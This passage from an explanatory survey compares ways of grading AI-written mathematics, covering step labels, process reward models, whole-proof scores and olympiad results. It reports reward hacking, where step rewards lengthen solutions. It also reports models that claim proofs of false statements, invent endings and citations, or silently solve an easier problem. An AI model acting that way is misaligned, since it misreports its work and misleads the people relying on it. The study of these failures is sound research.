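The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on answers alone left many more errors in the reasoning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locating errors, because a model that imitates a human solution sees a whole worked example, not just a label. The fairest comparison for step labels is between the fourth and fifth rows, where only the reward model changes. Step labels did slightly better there, but the difference was smaller than the disagreement between the human graders.

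The gap is probably this small because the reward model trained on answers had largely learned to check steps. Its judgements of steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. That would also explain the last row, where reinforcement learning against this reward model removed most of the excess reasoning errors without any human solutions or step labels. They warn that the effect may occur only on problems where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

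### The same labeller with and without locations

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems and trained only the graders, not the writer. They tested each grader by *best-of-N* selection: the writer produces N solutions per problem, the grader picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks its final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, a grader trained on PRM800K's human step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and a grader trained on final answers, and its lead grew with N. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, with N = 100, the step-trained grader scored 72.9%, the answer-trained grader 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

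The two graders in this well-known result learned from different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The step-trained grader learned mostly from wrong solutions that looked convincing, chosen to expose its weaknesses. The other grader learned from a random sample about ten times as large, in which solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as correct.

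The team therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, using the large step-trained grader to label solutions. They treated a step as incorrect if the grader gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. From these judgements they made two sets of labels for the same solutions. One set labelled each step up to the first incorrect one, and the other labelled only the whole solution, as correct if it had no incorrect steps. They made a third set by checking final answers.

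The small graders trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large grader's verdicts came second, and those trained on final answers came third. The gap between second and third shows how much it helps to judge the reasoning and not just the answer. The top two groups were trained on the same solutions, with the same judgements from the same labeller, so the gap between them is the cleanest available test of how much it helps to know where the error is.

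The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the scoring method changed too. The step-trained graders combined their scores for all the steps, while the others used one score at the end of the solution. A grader succeeded if it chose a solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning was invalid. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on these scores, so the experiment can't show that marking where errors occur makes a model write better solutions.

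Lightman and colleagues think their results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In the second experiment, too, a little step labelling worked about as well as a lot of outcome labelling. The advantage of step labels became clear when both kinds were plentiful.

### Turning step scores into one score

A grader that scores steps has to combine the scores before it can rank solutions. If pᵢ is its estimate of the probability that step i is correct, the two common formulas are

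product score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

minimum score = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Suppose solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has four steps that score 0.98, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.98. B ranks higher if we multiply the step scores (about 0.66, against 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 for A), but A ranks higher if we take the lowest step score (0.95, against 0.70 for B).

The product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided each pᵢ is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. It penalises long solutions, since every extra step adds a little doubt. The minimum doesn't penalise length, but it gives a solution with five doubtful steps a similar score to a solution with one. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, whose grader scored 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

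Neither formula accounts for a step's role in the proof. B gets the same score whether its doubtful step is a side remark, which a human marker would ignore, or the central lemma, in which case B may deserve no marks.

### Labels from sampled endings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, popularised the Monte Carlo method, which labels a step by sampling endings to the solution. With K endings, the label takes one of two forms:

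soft label = (number of endings with the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one ending has the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Researchers still use both kinds of label, as in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, which is not necessarily a valid step.

To show the difference, we can rewrite the divisibility theorem as a question with a numerical answer: if 12 divides n², what is the largest number that must divide n? The answer is 6. Suppose a solver writes "4 divides n², so 4 divides n", and a model then writes eight endings. If three of them correct the mistake and reach 6, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, although the step is false. On a harder problem, a true and useful step may get a 0 because the model can't do what comes next and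 all eight endings fail.

These step labels help a model reach correct final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, reinforcement learning with step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using rewards from a grader trained on final answers raised it to 31.3%.

They are much worse for finding errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on different kinds of step label and tested them in two ways. One test measured balanced F1 on ProcessBench, where the grader has to find the first error. In the other, the grader picked the best of eight solutions, and the choice was judged by its final answer.

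| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error | Right answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled endings, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled endings, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement, the same 860,000 | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels from PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes only from the labels. Human labels were best for finding errors, even though their dataset was the smallest. The order of the last three rows reverses in the final column, because a label that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer is well suited to picking right answers. The differences in that column are small, though, and no grader beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that existing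 step graders often gave their lowest score to the line stating the final answer, which suggests that the graders had partly shifted from checking steps to checking answers.

A grader's success in best-of-N selection is therefore weak evidence that it can locate errors. To address this, the team kept only the solutions for which the error location inferred from the sampled endings matched the one given by the language model. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting grader found errors about as well as the one trained on all of the language model's judgements.

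### Why step graders struggle with proofs

Most step graders learned from problems with final answers to check, which proofs don't have. One automatic way to label a step is to sample several endings from it and check whether they reach the correct answer. This would pass every step of a proof, because the conclusion is given in advance and any ending can state it. Human labels avoid this problem, but the ones in PRM800K come from fairly short solutions in which the final answer often reveals a mistake.

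*LeanPRM* measures how badly such training transfers. It compares two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, trained for the same number of updates, one on PRM800K and the other on proofs with step labels from Lean. On IMO-GradingBench, the collection of human-marked olympiad proofs, the PRM800K-trained grader accepted about 79% of proofs, although human markers had given full marks to only about 30%. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The grader trained on proofs did so 35.9% of the time, which is better but still poor.

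On ProcessBench, however, the PRM800K-trained grader scored higher, with 83.0 to the other's 74.9. So the human labels had taught the model to find errors in solutions like those it had trained on. As the team acknowledges, the experiment can't separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of training on proofs. It did rule out general practice in mathematics as a sufficient explanation, because a third copy, trained to get right final answers, improved from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own validation problems but became no better at checking proofs.

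Better data may not solve the problem of bad proofs that fail because they leave something out, like o3's attempt at the functional equation. To notice the omission, a grader has to compare the argument with the theorem, which is closer to marking the whole proof than to checking each line.

The reward in *LeanPRM* combines both judgements. If R_c is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, then its reward on a flawed proof is

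r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if not)

Multiplying the two shares stops a grader from scoring well by giving every step the same label. But the formula gives the first error no extra weight. Steps 4 to 6 of the divisibility proof all count as incorrect under the team's convention, so a grader that flags only step 4 scores 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3, or about 0.53. A grader that misses step 4 and flags steps 5 and 6 scores about 0.77, even though the reasoning fails at step 4.

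### Training on a score for the whole proof

By 2025, language models could score a complete proof well enough for researchers to use the score as a reward. This gave them an alternative to rewarding final answers. Many proofs have no final answer, and Guo and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often reach them by unsound reasoning.

The most influential published method for training a grader on whole-proof scores comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematical experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's prediction.

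A grader could earn this reward in full by giving the divisibility proof the right low score, even if it blamed step 3, which is sound. To prevent this, the team trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the problems named in an analysis exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, some of that gain may reflect the meta-verifier's biases. Still, the team had found that a score alone doesn't teach a grader to give real reasons, and they fixed this without numbering any steps.

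The writer then learned from the grader. It had to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for its own proof and q is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. A response in the wrong format got nothing. If the grader gives the divisibility proof 0, a writer that claims full marks earns 0, while one that explains the mistake accurately earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The writer is therefore better off admitting an error than hiding it, and better still if it corrects the error before answering.

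In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) train a much smaller proof-writing model, with 4 billion parameters, on marks from 0 to 7. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and a 20-billion-parameter model used these schemes to mark proofs during training. The team says it used no process rewards. The trained model scored 40% on a set of olympiad-style proof problems on its own, and 57% with a test-time procedure that let it reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem.

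Partial credit helps when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four attempts get 0, 0, 1 and 3 out of 7. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four 0, so the advantages are zero. With marks, the average is 1 and the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and 2, so training favours the most promising attempt. The mark doesn't identify the good steps within that attempt, as the location of the first wrong step would. But marks can be used to compare attempts that fail for unrelated reasons, and this kind of reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts.

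The IMO 2026 system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also used this approach. Its reinforcement learning reward was largely the same as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but without the self-assessment part. The team trained on 9,597 problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts, so that most groups of attempts would contain both successes and failures.

### Where locations are still useful

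Information about specific errors still matters in these systems, mainly for training graders and revising proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a grader earns its reward when its analysis agrees with the experts' record of what is wrong with a proof, so a correct verdict alone isn't enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues train the proof-writing model on the score, but for revisions they also give it analyses of its earlier proofs, preferring those that report a problem, and ask for a better version.

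Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, do base rewards directly on where the first error occurs. They work with formal proofs, where the proof checker reports which command fails first. They give positive credit to commands before the first failure and negative or no credit from that point onwards. They argue that the chance of producing a valid proof falls to zero at the first error and stays there. This is reasonable for a fixed piece of Lean code, but someone writing a proof in ordinary prose can correct an error, for example by noticing that 4 isn't prime, replacing it with 2 and finishing the proof.

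Yang, Bai and colleagues use the location of the first error to teach a model a correction. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and sampled 32 continuations per problem.

| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Successful continuations |
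|---|---|---|
| After the faulty step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the faulty step | 31 | 0.07% |
| After the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

Restarting the model from just before the error barely helped, because it still couldn't work out the next step. The error's location became useful once the model also had a better step, and it needed the reference solution to write a good one. Training on these corrections, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, raised accuracy on olympiad-level questions by nearly 14%. These questions had final answers, so the result may not carry over to proofs.

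Step rewards can also do harm. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training method adjusts step rewards according to whether the final answer is right, so that a wrong solution isn't rewarded for a series of plausible steps. Without this adjustment, accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, and solutions to some harder problems became longer. When each good-looking step is rewarded, writing more of them can increase the total reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of step reward tried on two datasets, with models of three sizes, worked. The criteria for a good step differed too much between linear algebra and logic.

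### How strong the evidence for whole-proof scores is

Human marking is evidence that systems trained on whole-proof scores can write good proofs. Experts judged that *DeepSeekMath-V2* solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The official IMO graders marked the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. These results are much better evidence of proof-writing ability than best-of-N scores on problems with final answers.

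These results don't show that scoring a whole proof teaches a model more than marking its first error would, because no team has published a matching system trained on located errors in ordinary-language proofs. Other methods may also have contributed to the results. Both systems wrote hundreds or thousands of proofs per problem and revised them repeatedly. The second combined three versions of its model, only one of which had this additional reinforcement learning on proofs. Qu and colleagues first trained their proof-writing model to imitate proofs from *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

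Whole-proof scores also pass the grader's mistakes on to the model being trained. During IMO 2026, the internal graders in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* estimated a score of about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded, and a separate panel of models later agreed with the estimate. The whole difference came from the two problems on which the system had earned only one point. If models all miss the same errors, adding more of them to the panel won't help, and a proof-writing model rewarded by such graders could learn to produce more proofs with those errors.

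Repeating the second experiment by Lightman and colleagues with proofs could settle the question. One grader would judge a single set of proofs, and researchers would train three copies of the same proof-writing model, one on the grader's verdicts, one on its marks and one on the locations it gives for the first wrong step. Human experts would then grade the proofs each copy writes. *LeanPRM* would be a natural source of the locations, but its team has trained only graders and leaves training proof writers to future work.

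## What each judgement shows about how models reason

Researchers use step labels and marks as evidence about how a model reasons. Step labels can expose faulty reasoning behind a right answer and show how far a model gets before its first mistake. Marks show how much of a problem the model can solve. Both are indirect evidence, because a grader sees only the finished text, not how the model arrived at it.

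### Errors behind right answers

ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer contain errors more often on harder problems. The table shows the rates that Zheng and colleagues found. It also shows the average length of all flawed solutions, whether their final answer is right or wrong, and the steps where a large share of their first errors occur.

| Problems | Right answers with an error in the steps | Average steps, flawed solutions | Common places for the first error |
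|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 5.3 | Steps 1 to 4 |
| Competition (MATH) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 6.8 | Steps 1 to 4 |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 8.9 | Steps 2 to 6 |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 8.6 | Steps 2 to 6 |

Harder problems have longer solutions, but length explains little of the rise. If an error is equally likely at every step and 3.5% of five-step solutions contain one, the chance of an error is about 0.7% per step. At that rate, only about 5% of eight-step solutions would contain an error. To reach 51.8%, the chance per step would have to be about 9%. The models therefore made more mistakes per step on harder problems, even in solutions that reached the right answer.

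The rate rose with problem difficulty for every model Zheng and colleagues examined, and no model was much worse than the rest. This suggests that the cause is the difficulty of the problems rather than one model's habits, although all the models came from only two families, Qwen and Llama.

These rates count any erroneous step, however trivial. A verdict on the whole proof better shows how often the faults are serious. Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a valid proof, even though their judges could pass a proof with two minor faults. The rejected proofs therefore had something worse than one or two minor faults, such as a missing argument.

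### Where errors fall

If every step were equally likely to go wrong, step 1 would be the most common place for a first error, because a first error can come in a later step only if step 1 is correct. The olympiad-level collections don't fit that pattern. The opening step is probably safer because it often only sets up the problem. In the solution about cos 568°, for example, the first step just states that the cosine repeats every 360°.

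Hard2Verify uses newer models and harder problems than ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues report that its solutions usually begin well and go wrong after a few steps, with errors tending to fall in the middle. The two teams count errors differently, so this doesn't necessarily mean that solutions first go wrong later than in ProcessBench. If a ten-step solution first fails at step 3, ProcessBench counts one error, at that step. Hard2Verify may count eight, at steps 3 to 10, because it also marks steps that depend on a mistake as incorrect. Few solutions are long enough to have errors at very high step numbers, so the total can peak in the middle even if most first errors come early.

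### Many good steps, few good proofs

A model can get most of its steps right and still write almost no correct proofs. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Across all three models, 58% of steps and 21% of solutions were correct.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a solver gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, the chance of getting all n steps right is rⁿ. With r = 0.95 and n = 10,

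0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four proofs in ten contain an error, although 19 steps in 20 are correct. Small differences also compound. At 97% per step, the solver would get 74% of ten-step proofs right. This may be why GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was larger for whole solutions than for steps.

But real errors aren't independent. If Claude's solutions had ten steps each, and each step had an independent 50% chance of being right, only about one solution in a thousand would be correct throughout. The actual figure was one in 18, so its errors must cluster in some solutions. This is partly because of Pandit and colleagues' strict rule for later steps, and partly because some problems are easier than others. A model that never errs on half of the problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half still averages 95% per step, but it gets 67% of ten-step proofs right instead of the 60% expected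 if errors were independent.

The assumption that every step after the first mistake is wrong doesn't fit the data either. For 4 of 72 ten-step solutions to be sound, a constant chance of getting through each step without a first mistake would have to be about 75%. Only about 28% of the steps would then be correct on average, but more than half of Claude's were. Its first mistakes must have come later than a constant rate predicts, or many of its later steps didn't depend on them, or both.

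A success rate per step also depends on how someone divides the proof into steps. If each step in the ten-step example were split in two, a solver that still produced sound proofs 60% of the time would have a success rate of about 97.5% per step, even though its reasoning was no better.

The average also doesn't show what the solver finds hard. Suppose a second solver gets nine routine steps right 99.9% of the time and the one difficult step right 60% of the time. Its average is 96% and 59% of its proofs are sound, almost the same as for the solver who is 95% reliable on every step. But the second solver needs an idea for the difficult step, whereas the first needs to be more careful throughout. Labels on several attempts at the same problem would distinguish them, because nearly all of the second solver's errors would be in the same step.

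### What a location leaves out

The location of an error doesn't show whether the error matters. Yeadon and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 154 physics solutions that reached the right answer, but the reasoning depended on the error in only two of them (1.3% of the 154).

In both cases, the model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. One question asked which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass.

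The other question was how many values in a list lie below 14. The model's reasoning included the false claim that every value except zero occurs exactly twice. It treated two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as one repeated value. Both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

A list of step numbers does not distinguish harmless errors from other errors. One model made a mistake about the phase of a wave that had passed through a slab of material, but the question asked only for the wave's amplitude. In another solution, a formula contained an extra factor equal to 1 or −1, which appeared twice and cancelled.

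Two lucky answers are too few to show how often models reach the right answer by luck, and the team sorted the errors itself. Since Yeadon and colleagues accept true claims without proof, a model that guessed the answer from a pattern could be marked as making no errors. This is probably one reason their results look so much better than o3's under Dekoninck and colleagues' rules, under which a proof fails if it extends a pattern without proving it. The physics solutions also came from newer models.

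The steps after the first error can matter too. Suppose the first error is in step 3 of ten, and the solver has a 95% chance of getting each of the remaining seven steps right. The chance that those steps contain another mistake is about 30%, so repairing step 3 may not be enough. Two solutions may also both fail first at step 3, one because of a wrong sign in a method that works and the other because its method can't work, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model had a good idea has to read the rest.

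### How marks for AI proofs have changed

Marks are better evidence of how much a model can do, and they have risen quickly. In spring 2025, most AI proofs of olympiad problems earned little or nothing. On USAMO 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% of the points and every other model they tested less than 5%.

Partial credit was common for the models of mid-2025. On the 145 competition problems that Ma and colleagues used, even the strongest models scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on fewer than 30% of problems. The average mark was 3.09 on Putnam problems and 1.26 on problems from the US olympiad team selection tests. The best models in *MathArena* (2025) got less than 40% of the points on IMO 2025, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 35 out of 42 on the same problems, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

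By the end of that year, a DeepSeek model in a system that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs scored 86% on the Putnam. *Beyond Benchmarks* estimates that this score would have placed it among the top three human participants. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. In July 2026, RedNote's model became the first AI to get full marks at the IMO, according to Chen. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. Huawei also announced a perfect score.

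An average can hide how the marks are spread. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, each model attempted each of the six USAMO 2026 problems four times, for 24 proofs and 168 available points. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, losing three points, so at least 21 of its proofs got full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%, or 79 points. It could have earned them with 11 perfect proofs and two points elsewhere, or with 24 half-finished proofs marked 3 or 4 out of 7, which would suggest very different abilities. The first is probably closer to the truth, since olympiad marks cluster near the ends of the scale.

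Scores in the middle also depend more on the grader. The three models that marked these proofs before the human review gave GPT-5.4 between 95.2% and 95.8%, and the human reviewers settled on 95.2%. The same three models gave Claude Opus 4.6 scores of 47.0%, 58.9% and 66.1%. Graders can easily agree on a complete proof, so marks are most reliable for the models that make the fewest mistakes.

### What a 3 can't tell apart

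The polynomial problem from Ma and colleagues is marked out of 7, with 1 point for the reduction and 2 each for the counting argument, the zero coefficients and the lemma. A partly proved lemma earns 1 point. If no points are deducted, a proof can score 3 in five different ways.

One solver might complete the reduction and the counting argument, then get stuck partway through a valid approach. Another might complete the reduction and prove the lemma, but not know how to connect the two. The lemma follows from a standard theorem in calculus, so this solver may only have remembered a useful fact. Both score 3, but the first probably needs a hint about the next step, and the second is missing the middle of the argument.

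The mark also doesn't show whether the solver knew that the proof was incomplete. A student who writes "I can't finish this case" and one who invents an ending may get the same partial credit. Models have usually invented an ending. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of them, 109 of which came from o3.

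Even a nearly perfect olympiad score is weak evidence that a model can recognize when it has no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests this directly by altering results from recent research papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | False statements it did not claim to prove |
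|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 got almost full marks on the olympiad but claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the false statements came from research and were harder to judge than school problems. But when an olympiad problem asks for a proof, the solver can assume that one exists, so the marks don't show what a model does when no proof exists.

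Proofs that get full marks can also differ in method and style. On the two geometry problems of USAMO 2026, many models avoided geometric arguments and wrote pages of algebra. The human judges also found GPT-5.4's proofs consistently easier to follow than those of other models, while Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to follow. A correct proof by brute calculation gets the same 7 points as a short one that explains why the theorem is true, and marking the first wrong step doesn't distinguish them either, because neither proof has one.

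### Errors that belong to the whole argument

Some failures are hard to describe with either a step number or a mark. The best examples come from First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians who posed the questions tested leading AI systems on them and wrote down what went wrong. From these notes, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, identify four kinds of failure:

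- *citation fabrication*, where the model invents a paper or a theorem
- *premise smuggling*, where it asserts an important claim as background knowledge, without proof or citation
- *silent problem reformulation*, where it solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original
- *a local-to-global compatibility gap*, where it proves something in each small region but never checks that the pieces fit together

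Marking the first wrong step describes premise smuggling well, because that step contains the whole problem. One question asked whether two probability distributions are equivalent, meaning that they rule out exactly the same events. A model began by claiming, as "a fundamental result", that one of them was equivalent to a simpler, well-known distribution. The claim is false in three dimensions, the case in the question, and it led to a wrong answer even though the model's deductions from it were valid.

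An invented theorem also appears in a particular step, but the grader may not be able to detect it without looking it up, because the theorem may sound plausible and the steps that use it may follow logically. On a topology question, several attempts attributed lemmas to a real paper that doesn't contain them.

If a model proves a different statement, there may be no false step to mark. Suppose a solver tries to prove the divisibility theorem by writing, "12 is 2 × 6, so every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6." This is true and fully justified, but the theorem assumes that 12 divides n², not n. A grader can find the mistake only by comparing the proof with the theorem. One question in First Proof required a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions. The model used a standard recipe that builds the process directly from that distribution, which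 the question had excluded.

Compatibility gaps are similar. Suppose Ann and Ben are both free on Monday, Ben and Cat on Tuesday, and Ann and Cat on Wednesday. Every pair can meet, but it doesn't follow that all three can. A grader could mark the conclusion as the error, but all the work before it is correct, and the argument is missing a check that all three are free on the same day. In a First Proof question about smoothing a surface with corners, the model showed how to smooth it near each corner but didn't check that the adjustments agreed where the regions overlapped.

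A marker would rightly refuse full marks in all four cases, so judging the whole proof handles these failures better than searching for the first false line. But the mark wouldn't distinguish a solver who misunderstood the question from one who invented a source. A short written comment would be more useful than either the mark or the number of the first wrong step.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. All eight relied on an important unjustified premise. They could not confirm that any of the citations were invented. Their software matched 16 of the 22 citations to real papers, but its test was lenient and accepted one that had an author's initials wrong.

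They then tested software that looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a model whether each one hid an important unproved claim. The five claims it flagged were all real problems, but it found them in only four of the eight proofs. In most of the others, the model that wrote the proof had used a real result or technique where it didn't apply, without any such phrase, and a grader has to know a theorem's conditions to catch that.

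Eight proofs are too few to show which failures are most common. The pair chose these three questions because the mathematicians had already reported invented citations or smuggled premises on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also weaker than the systems in the original test, and models have improved since then. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a report on a second set of First Proof problems, describes models as particularly good at finding obscure references. The graders of that set counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal might accept a paper with small revisions. Some proofs were so close to meeting or missing this standard that the final scores were open to dispute.

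### The search behind the proof

A written proof need not show how the model found it, and more careful grading can't remove this limit on both judgements. Yeadon and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced an answer, and that a model can reach a right answer from memory or by guessing. In the violin question, the model gave a bad reason for "down", but nobody can tell from the text whether the answer came from a good reason it didn't state, from memory or from luck.

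A model can also produce a sound proof from memory, so a grader who reads a correct proof of an old problem can't tell whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Ma and colleagues found that marks were consistently lower on problems published after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, than on problems published before it. The models may have seen solutions to some of the older problems, but the team says it's also possible that they cope less well with unfamiliar ones.

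A proof chosen as the best of several attempts is a poor sample of the model's reasoning. Suppose a solver gets 60% of its ten-step proofs right, as in the earlier calculation. If it writes five proofs independently and a reliable grader picks the best, the chosen proof will be correct 99% of the time. The solver still makes a mistake in one step out of 20, but readers almost never see one. Dekoninck and colleagues measured a smaller effect in o4-mini, whose proofs were correct 26% of the time, or 47% when the model wrote eight proofs per problem and chose one by comparing them in pairs.

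The same uncertainty applies to errors. Step 4 of the divisibility proof, for example, could be a slip or a false belief. To find out, a researcher could give the model similar problems with other numbers. If it also writes "9 divides n², so 9 divides n", which fails for n = 3, it probably doesn't understand why the rule needs a prime.
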